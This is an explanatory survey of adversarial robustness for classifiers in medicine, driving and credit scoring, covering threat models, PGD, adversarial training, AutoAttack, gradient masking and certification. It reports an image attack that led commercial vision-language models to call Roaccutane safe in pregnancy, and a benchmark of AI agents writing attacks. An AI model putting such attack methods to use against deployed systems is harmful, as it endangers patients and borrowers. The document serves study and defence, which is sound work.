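# Comparing Defences Against Adversarial Inputs in Medicine, Driving and Finance

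## What a robustness result says

Adversarial robustness is how well a trained model keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately changes its input. Research on it grew out of computer security in the early 2010s. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two independent findings. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a classifier by computing a malicious change to its input, and Christian Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, where the altered pictures looked unchanged to a person. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example", which means an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that the model answers wrongly.

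Developers have since proposed many defences, including some for models that read medical scans, steer vehicles or score borrowers. The evidence for a defence usually takes one of two forms. An evaluator can attack the defended model and count how often it still answers correctly, or can show, either by proof or with a known chance of error, that no permitted change to an input alters the answer. Both methods produce a percentage, but they measure different things.

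### An altered photograph and an altered loan application

Roaccutane is an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) adjusted the pixels in a photograph of it until publicly available image-recognition networks represented it much as they represent Natalben, a prenatal supplement. They then showed the picture to six commercial models that answer questions about images, and asked whether the drug was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of the models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, said it was safe in all five trials. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave a warning. The attack required no knowledge of how the six models work internally. The team had found that prominent lettering makes a picture harder to attack, so they allowed each pixel value to change by up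 to 32/255 of its range, four times the limit in most of the paper's other attacks.

A loan application gives an attacker less room to alter the input. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained models on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and altered only fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as annual income, debt-to-income ratio and revolving credit balance. Each numerical field could move by up to a tenth of its range. The attacks aimed to make the models classify defaulted loans as "fully paid". Under attack, an undefended logistic regression predicted about 15,947 defaults, down roughly 7% from 17,232. This effect is milder than the one on the drug photograph, but each risky loan the model misses costs the lender money.

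What counts as a small change also differs between the two cases, because the columns of a table, unlike pixels, are not interchangeable. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. They imagine a loan applicant who leaves the salary unchanged, because a loan officer will check it, and alters a field that nobody looks at, such as the number of pets. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) instead measures changes by the effort they take. An applicant can change an email address or the hour of the application with negligible effort, but would need forged documents to change other fields.

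### Threat models and distances

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the drug photograph example, the attackers wanted one particular false answer and knew nothing about the target models' weights. Three of the four attacks on the credit models used full knowledge of the model. For tests of a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, since a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, because an attacker without limits can simply replace the picture.

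The attacker's capabilities fix the perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of an input that the threat model allows. For images it usually consists of every valid image within some distance ε of the original, and ε is the radius. "Valid" excludes, for example, pixels brighter than white. Two distances dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.
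- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root.

If an attacker changes a three-pixel picture from brightness (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixels change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.04, and the ℓ2 distance is √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05. With a radius of 0.04, the new picture is therefore inside the ℓ∞ perturbation set but outside the ℓ2 one. The ℓ∞ set is a cube around the original, and the ℓ2 set is a ball that just fits inside it. The cube's corners are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.04 × √3, or about 0.069, from the original.

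The result can depend on those corners. Suppose a model adds the first and third pixels, subtracts the second, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 1. The original scores 1.10, and "yes" is correct. The altered picture above scores 1.17, so an evaluator who tried only that change would find no error. But the corner (0.46, 0.24, 0.76) scores 0.98, which changes the output to "no" and makes it an adversarial example under the ℓ∞ limit. Under an ℓ2 limit of the same 0.04, the score can fall by at most 0.04 × √3, to about 1.03, so the output stays "yes" everywhere in the ball. The model is therefore robust at this input to a radius of 0.04 under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

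The discrepancy grows with the number of pixels. For a colour image with 3,072 values, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 test set, the ℓ∞ corners are √3072 ≈ 55 times as far away in ℓ2 as the radius. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the same arithmetic to explain why invisible changes can have large effects. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction produces many tiny changes that add up to move the score by εmn. In the paper's best-known picture, a change about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can store turned "panda" into "gibbon" (labels as reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

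### Four accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point in their perturbation sets. The two can differ greatly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Attacks were enough to establish the 0% figure because robust accuracy cannot fall below zero.

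Usually nobody knows the true figure. A perturbation set holds far too many images to try one by one, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that checking the whole set by other means is computationally intractable in general. Random sampling helps little: if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have, by the reckoning of Carlini and colleagues, just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. Evaluators therefore run search algorithms that look for the worst change. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks that the evaluator tried. A better attack tomorrow can lower it, so the figure belongs to a date and a set of attacks, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) stress in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*

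Certified accuracy bounds the true figure from below. A certificate is a proof, or a statement with a known failure probability, that the model's answer is constant over an input's perturbation set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the given radius. Correctness is a separate condition because, as Brau and colleagues observe, a certificate for a misclassified input guarantees only that the model gives the same wrong answer for nearby inputs.

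The order of the three robust figures follows from the sets of test inputs they count. Let C be the set of inputs that the model answers correctly and that have a certificate, R the set that it answers correctly throughout the perturbation set, and A the set that it answers correctly both in their original form and at every point the attacks reached.

1. If an input is in C, its answer is right at the original and constant around it, so it is right throughout. Every member of C is in R.
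2. If an input is in R, the model is right at every permitted point, including the points that the attacks reached. Every member of R is in A.
3. Dividing the sizes of the sets by the number of test inputs gives: certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Clean accuracy is higher than all three. The argument assumes that no permitted change alters the correct answer, which is why the radius is kept small.

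For attacked accuracy to be at least as high as certified accuracy, both must also use the same model, inputs and threat model, and the certificates must be valid. The first condition is easy to miss with randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Its certificates cover the vote, so an attack on the underlying network alone tests a different classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares figures that differ in both threat model and inputs. It sets attacks with an ℓ∞ limit beside certificates with the same numerical limit in ℓ2. Its attacked figures also count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while its certified figures count all inputs. If a model gets 80 of 100 inputs right and 72 of those stay right under attack, the first convention gives 90% and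 the second gives 72%. The attacked figure exceeds the certified one in every row, as expected, but the comparison cannot confirm that ordering, and the paper calls it a consistency check, not a proof.

Attack results are also hard to compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on learned physical systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or goals. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues argue that an ℓ∞ attack does not break a defence whose developers claimed only ℓ2 robustness, though the finding may still be useful.

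Some certificates are more reliable than others. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it never issues a certificate for an input that lacks the property. Smoothing is not quite sound, because each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore labels its headline figure "approximate" and shows how to turn it into a lower bound that holds with high probability. If an attack under matching conditions breaks a certified input, the certificate was false.

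### Ten inputs, and some real intervals

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on ten inputs, attacks it, and then runs a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates that property.

| Inputs | Unchanged | After the attacks | Verifier's result | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | correct | correct | certificate | yes |
| 7–8 | correct | correct | undecided | unknown |
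| 9 | correct | wrong | none possible | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | irrelevant | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 80% and certified accuracy is 60%. True robust accuracy on these ten inputs is 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on inputs 7 and 8, and the table gives no reason to prefer 70%. A stronger attack might succeed on one of these two inputs, and a longer verifier run or a tighter proof method might certify one. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in their survey, *SoK*, that when an input has no certificate, it may not be robust, or the method may be too loose to prove that it is.

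Sometimes the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) obtained either an adversarial example or a certificate for every test input to a classifier of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the inputs, so true robust accuracy on that test set was exactly 95.62%. This required a small network and a verifier that always reaches an answer given enough time.

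Elsewhere the width depends heavily on how the developers trained the model. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, report two networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The first came from certified training, which shapes a model so that a verifier can prove its answers constant. It had 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% accuracy under attack, an interval of about three points. The second came from adversarial training, which uses attacked versions of the training inputs. It had 72.41% accuracy under attack but a certified accuracy of about zero, because the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten inputs within its limit of 1,000 seconds each. The second network may well be more robust, since Li and colleagues note that exhaustive verification of small adversarially trained models has confirmed high robustness, but these figures alone cannot show whether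 it is.

### Two meanings of certification

In the research literature, certification means producing certificates, each about one model, one input and one perturbation set, but usage varies. Mangal and colleagues find "certified defence" applied to a training method, a score on a test set, and a run-time check that makes the model abstain when no certificate is available. In medicine, transport and finance, certification has an older meaning, which is a regulator's or assessor's decision that a product may be sold or used. "Product approval" is a clearer name for that decision. Its requirements vary by sector and cover much more than small changes to an input.

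The research sense of the word carries some of the authority of the older sense. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the word "heavily implies an absolute improvement to model security", although even an adversarial example can receive a certificate. A program that called every scan healthy would receive a certificate for every scan at any radius. Anyone who mistakes a certificate for product approval may use a system on patients, passengers or borrowers because its answers are stable, even though nobody has shown that they are correct.

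## Robustness measured by attack

Accuracy under attack depends on how well the attack searches the perturbation set. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. Researchers have built a training method, a standard test and a public leaderboard around this kind of search. But the search can miss damaging perturbations even when a model is not robust, so many published defences once looked stronger than they were.

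### Projected gradient descent

The most common search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss function L, which is larger the worse the model's answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out the procedure, which for an ℓ∞ limit of ε runs as follows:

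1. Pick a random starting point x₀ in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, ∇L(xᵢ, y), where y is the correct label.
3. Add a small step α to every pixel with a positive gradient, and subtract α from every pixel with a negative one.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set, by clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
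5. Return to step 2, perhaps 1,000 times, and then check whether the model misclassifies the final picture.

In symbols, xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))). Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.

The three-pixel model from the previous section answers "yes" if its score, the first pixel minus the second plus the third, exceeds 1. The original picture is (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), the correct answer is "yes", and the radius is 0.04. If PGD starts at (0.52, 0.19, 0.79) with α = 0.02, the initial score is 1.12. The loss rises as the score falls, so before clipping, each step lowers the first and third pixels by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02. The first step reaches (0.50, 0.21, 0.77), with a score of 1.06. The second lowers the third pixel to 0.75, which clipping raises to 0.76, and the score is 1.01. The third step, again with clipping, reaches the corner (0.46, 0.24, 0.76), where the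 score is 0.98 and the model answers "no".

This model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and always points PGD in the right direction. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and the search can stall where every small step lowers the loss, even if an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the set. Evaluators therefore take more steps and restart from new points. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such evaluations are particularly sensitive to settings and to details of the code, so a figure for "accuracy under PGD" means little unless these are reported with it.

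### Adversarial training

Developers can use the same search to build a defence. Standard training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Mądry's group proposed, minimises the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

θ* = argmin_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the change to the input and E is the average over training examples. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss inside the brackets, and the developer chooses the network's weights to minimise the average of that maximum loss. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it by running PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

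If the attack used in adversarial training is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Athalye and colleagues tested the adversarial training method of Mądry's group on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). The model kept 47% accuracy under attack, and they concluded that the group's claims held. Eight years later, Zhang and colleagues still describe adversarial training as empirically robust, but they add that it scales poorly with model size, does not carry over to other threat models, and lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports an average drop in clean accuracy of about 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

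### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every team chooses its own attack settings, nobody can compare the results, and no team has much reason to look for the settings that hurt its own defence most. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four main components:

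- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD** pushes the input towards particular wrong classes. It uses a different loss, the "difference of logits ratio". If a developer multiplies all of a model's output scores by 1,000, the answers stay the same, but the gradient of the cross-entropy can shrink to zero in the computer's arithmetic. A ratio of score differences cancels the factor.
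- **Targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary** looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a given wrong class.
- **Square Attack** alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help. It needs only the model's output scores, so useless gradients do not hinder it.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all of its component attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack breaks inputs 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks inputs 3 to 5. Each alone leaves accuracy at 70%, but together they reduce it to 50%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that AutoAttack produced stronger evaluations than the original publications in almost all cases.

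Their leaderboard, also called RobustBench, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. In April 2026 the best result on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was 73.71%, from a large 2024 network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%, so attacks overturned about one in five of its correct answers. The 2018 model from Mądry's group scored 44.04%. Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled. In July 2026 Bunzel counted 98 defended models in this category, none published after 2024.

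The runner-up shows why the ranking does not rely on AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse adds to the winning network an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, and Bunzel still calls it the most robust model. But an attack adapted to the operator brings it down to 73.10%, slightly below the same network without it. Further down the list, another defence adds a "neural ODE" block, a component that solves a differential equation, to an existing network. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators also tried adversarial examples made on the original network, which scores 66.56% by itself.

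Researchers disagree about how far a standard test can replace such tailored work. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence they target. RobustBench's maintainers reply that a fixed test is accurate in most cases if the models have usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop. They set these conditions because defences that violate them often just make gradient-based attacks harder. The leaderboard gives their position some support. Only three of its top 20 entries have a best known accuracy more than one point below the AutoAttack figure, and all three add a special component to an adversarially trained network. The agreement on the other entries is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because some of them may not have been tested with an adaptive attack.

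Papers outside the leaderboard report higher figures. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of the leaderboard's best model with one that compares distances. The modified model scored 76.4%, against 74.1% for the original under the same attack settings. Wang warned that the new layer ruins the gradients, which would make a naive test misleading, and built an attack that uses smoother approximations of the defended model. This is more careful than running AutoAttack alone, but the 2.3-point lead is small compared with the 7 points that the neural ODE defence lost to a better attack.

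### Why a failed attack proves little

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An attack can fail because the model is robust, or because something blocked the search for an adversarial input.

The three-pixel model can illustrate the latter. Suppose a defender adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest hundredth before computing the score. Plotted against any one pixel, the score now looks like a staircase, flat almost everywhere. The gradient is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point at (0.52, 0.19, 0.79), and the evaluator records a success for the defence. But rounding does not change the corner (0.46, 0.24, 0.76), and the model still outputs "no" there, so the adversarial example remains.

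Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes it unavoidable, and describe three causes, each with a remedy:

- **Operations without a useful gradient**, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the model's output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a step that barely changes the picture, it often suffices to pretend that the step is not there. In the example, PGD then reaches the corner as before. The method's name is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.
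- **Randomness.** If a defence resizes each image at random, say, a gradient from a single run reflects one random draw and can point the wrong way for the next. The attacker should average over n draws r₁, …, rₙ: ∇E[f(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(x; rᵢ). This is Expectation over Transformation. An evaluator who skips the averaging mostly measures how noisy the gradient is.
- **Long internal computations.** A defence that repeatedly processes its own output behaves like an extremely deep network, in which gradients can shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker can search only among inputs that the process leaves unchanged, and so avoid computing gradients through it.

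Some developers have masked gradients on purpose. The defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input alters which outputs it keeps, so the model's scores change abruptly and the local gradient is a poor guide for an attack. On RobustBench, this model had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but repeated runs of Square Attack, together with another run of Auto-PGD, reduced that to 7.40%.

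An attack may also fail because it targets only part of the defence. Some systems pair a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. If an evaluator attacks only the classifier, the detector may catch most of the altered images, making the system look secure. Tramèr and colleagues got around many detectors by choosing an ordinary image of another class and altering the input until its representation inside the network matched that of the chosen image. They also found evaluations whose loss function was such a poor measure of success that even a perfect search for the highest loss could have missed an adversarial example, a problem that more computing time does not fix.

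### Re-tests of published defences

These failures were common in the published literature. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and one partially, leaving 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

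According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, they pushed the accuracy of every one well below the published figure. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

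Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, not at random, so their result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. They refuted the evidence for the underlying ideas but did not call the ideas themselves worthless. However, they chose the defences before knowing which would fail, and in twelve of the thirteen cases the original developers acknowledged that the attacks worked. In the remaining case, the developers did not reply.

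Much the same has now happened with defences against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's private training data. Some of these defences alter the gradients that the attacks use. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers kept testing such defences with fixed attacks, and that simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more private information.

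### Attacks written by AI agents

Adapting an attack to each defence takes expert time, so it is an obvious task to give AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents do it. One part of the benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code, and the other contains 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose writers had rewritten published methods to make them easy to analyse. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

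| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 75% is 18 of the 24 exercises. For research code, the March 2025 preprint gives Sonnet 3.5's total as nine of 51 in one place and six in another, so the final paper's 13% is the better figure to quote.

The agents' failures are poor evidence that the defences are robust. In the preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues broke the task into stages and recorded how far each agent got. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran 31 of the 51 research defences in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. Its one-step attack succeeded on 13 and its PGD attack on 11. Most defences therefore survived because the agent could not run their code as required or get gradients from it. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written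 for an early version of the TensorFlow library, largely because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. The successes also need some caution, because the team may have run some defences with poor settings and does not treat a broken implementation as a definitive break of the published method.

Opus 4 dates from 2025, and the published results include no 2026 model. Current agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could study earlier attack code and test their own ideas devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though these algorithms attacked language models.

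### Warning signs

An evaluator can often notice that an attack has failed for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues list five observations that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | With full access to the model, many small steps should find at least as much as one large step |
| An attack without access to the model's weights beats one with full access | Full access includes everything the other attacker can do |
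| An attack with no limit on the change leaves some answers correct | Without a limit, the attacker can replace the whole picture |
| A much larger radius does not raise the success rate | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none | Random sampling is normally a far weaker search |

The rounded three-pixel model shows the last of these signs. PGD does not move, but about one in 160 random points in the permitted cube makes the model output "no". Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may miss some cases of masked gradients.

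It also helps to compare an adaptive attack with a generic one such as AutoAttack. The adaptive attack can include the generic one and keep whichever result is worse for the model on each input, so it should never be the weaker of the two. If it is, the evaluator has probably made a mistake in its loss function or settings. A tie is harder to interpret. It is expected with plain adversarial training, which leaves the gradients usable, but it also occurs when the evaluator calls an attack adaptive without meaningfully tailoring it to the defence. For a defence built on top of an existing network, an evaluator can also make adversarial examples on that network and test the defended version on them, which takes little extra work. A defence that scores below its own base network has not improved robustness. This check exposed the weakness of the neural ODE defence.

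Faulty software can also mislead evaluators. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that many assessments of attacks use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions, so evaluators can choose a reliable one. Based on its results, *AttackBench* (Cinà, 2025) recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

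## Robustness that is proved or certified

Certification tries to prove that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer, whereas an attack searches for such a change. A certification method computes a limit on how far any permitted change can move the model's scores, and certifies the input if the answer stays the same even at that limit.

Researchers have three main ways of computing such limits. A verifier analyses an existing network, one input at a time. The structure of a Lipschitz network caps its sensitivity everywhere. Randomised smoothing replaces the network's answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input, and has a small chance of error.

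### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method a verifier can use. It replaces every number in the network with a range. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), whose two inputs each lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. ReLU, a very common nonlinear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. IBP goes through the network in order:

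1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].
2. ReLU turns this range into [0, 2].
3. The output y lies in 2 − [0, 2] = [0, 2].

These three steps prove that y is never negative, for infinitely many pairs of inputs. For a classifier, the verifier computes an upper bound on each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If every upper bound is negative, no wrong class can have the highest score, and the input gets a certificate.

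For the three-pixel model from the previous sections, at the picture (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, IBP bounds the score between 1.01 and 1.19. The whole range is above the threshold of 1, which certifies the answer "yes". At a radius of 0.04 the range starts at 0.98, so IBP gives no certificate, and none is possible because PGD found an adversarial example that scores exactly 0.98.

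IBP is exact in these examples because each input appears only once, but it overestimates the range of even a simple expression like x − x. If x lies in [−1, 1], IBP computes [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], although the result is always zero. This happens because IBP treats the two terms as independent. In a real network, all the neurons in a layer depend on the same pixels, so the same error recurs at every layer. Mao and colleagues note that the error grows exponentially with the network's depth.

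### Linear relaxation, and branch and bound

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input by enclosing the neuron between two linear functions of that input, so x − x cancels to zero. ReLU is harder to enclose because it bends at zero. If its input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining its two end points, and at least αz for any slope α from 0 to 1.

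Consider y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x in [−1, 1]. The first term is always at least as large as the second, so y is never negative. A verifier has to discover this from bounds:

- **IBP** puts the first term in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so it can only show that y ≥ −0.5.
- **Linear relaxation** bounds the first term from below by αx and the second from above by 0.25(x + 1). Together they give y ≥ (α − 0.25)x − 0.25. With α = 0.25 the x drops out, and y ≥ −0.25.

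The slope matters because α = 1 would give only y ≥ −1, a weaker bound than IBP gives. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts its slopes by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

Neither bound is tight enough to prove that y ≥ 0. Branch and bound proves it by splitting the problem at x = 0.5 and checking each case. If x ≤ 0.5, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = ReLU(x), which cannot be negative. If x ≥ 0.5, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

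In a larger network, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into two cases and computes new bounds for each. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. Once it has fixed the sign at every ReLU, the network is linear on that piece and the bounds are exact. The method is therefore complete, meaning that it finds either a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. But n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion when n is 30. Tight bounds usually remove most cases early, though nobody knows how to guarantee this. Brau and colleagues recount that Guy Katz's group proved complete verification of ReLU networks to be NP-complete. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems can need exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier stops at the relaxation, which is faster but leaves more inputs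 undecided.

The 2026 competition shows roughly what scale verifiers now attempt. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems with fixed time limits. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the limit averaged about 100 seconds per image. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, had 18 problems with a limit of about 20 minutes each. Entrants wanted to attempt it, but its inclusion alone does not show how often they succeeded. The two transformers for classifying images had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN won, followed by Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

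### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Certified training deals with loose bounds while the network is still learning. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point that PGD finds, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound on the true worst loss. For each training image, IBP computes the range of every score gap, and the loss function assumes that all gaps take their worst values at once. If this loss is small, IBP can prove that the network is robust at that image.

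Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues report that interval bound propagation (IBP), the least precise method, remains the most effective for training. Other researchers have attributed this to the loss surface, which tighter relaxations make less smooth, sometimes discontinuous, and therefore harder to optimise with gradient descent.

Training with IBP lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs, because keeping the ranges narrow suppresses much of what the network could otherwise compute. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* repeats an observation that a related training method restricted networks so much that many of their weights became exactly zero.

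Newer methods soften the bound. MTL-IBP, one of the most effective, mixes the two losses:

L = (1 − τ) · L_PGD + τ · L_IBP

If PGD finds a loss of 0.4 for an image and IBP gives an upper bound of 3.0, the true worst-case loss is between them. With τ = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.66. A larger τ makes the network easier to verify, and a smaller one constrains it less in fitting the data. Two related methods, SABR and TAPS, combine PGD and IBP differently. SABR runs PGD first, then applies IBP only to a small box around the point PGD found. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.

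The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is not an upper bound, and training alone does not certify the network. A verifier then uses branch and bound on the trained network to produce the certificates. This combination works better than training on a strict bound, but it still reduces clean accuracy considerably. These methods all concern ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Lipschitz certificates

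A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change. If two inputs are a distance r apart, the outputs are at most Lr apart. For a classifier whose vector of class scores has a known constant L under ℓ2, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius at an input x as:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The certified radius is the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up, divided by √2 · L. The √2 appears because the two scores can move towards each other. If the score vector moves by Lr in total, the gap closes fastest when the top score falls by Lr/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount, which narrows the gap by √2 · Lr. With scores of 3 and 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41.

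The three-pixel model has a single score, so the √2 does not apply. Its constant is √3, and the original picture's score of 1.10 is 0.10 above the threshold, so the radius is 0.10/√3 ≈ 0.058. Because the model is linear, this is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Such a certificate needs only the run of the network that computes the scores, but it is hard to find an L that is both valid and small. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that if one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most a, and the next by at most b, the two together stretch them by at most ab. Ten stacked blocks, each with a constant of 2, therefore give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With that L, the margin of 2 that certified a radius of 1.41 certifies only about 0.0014, roughly a third of one grey level in a single pixel.

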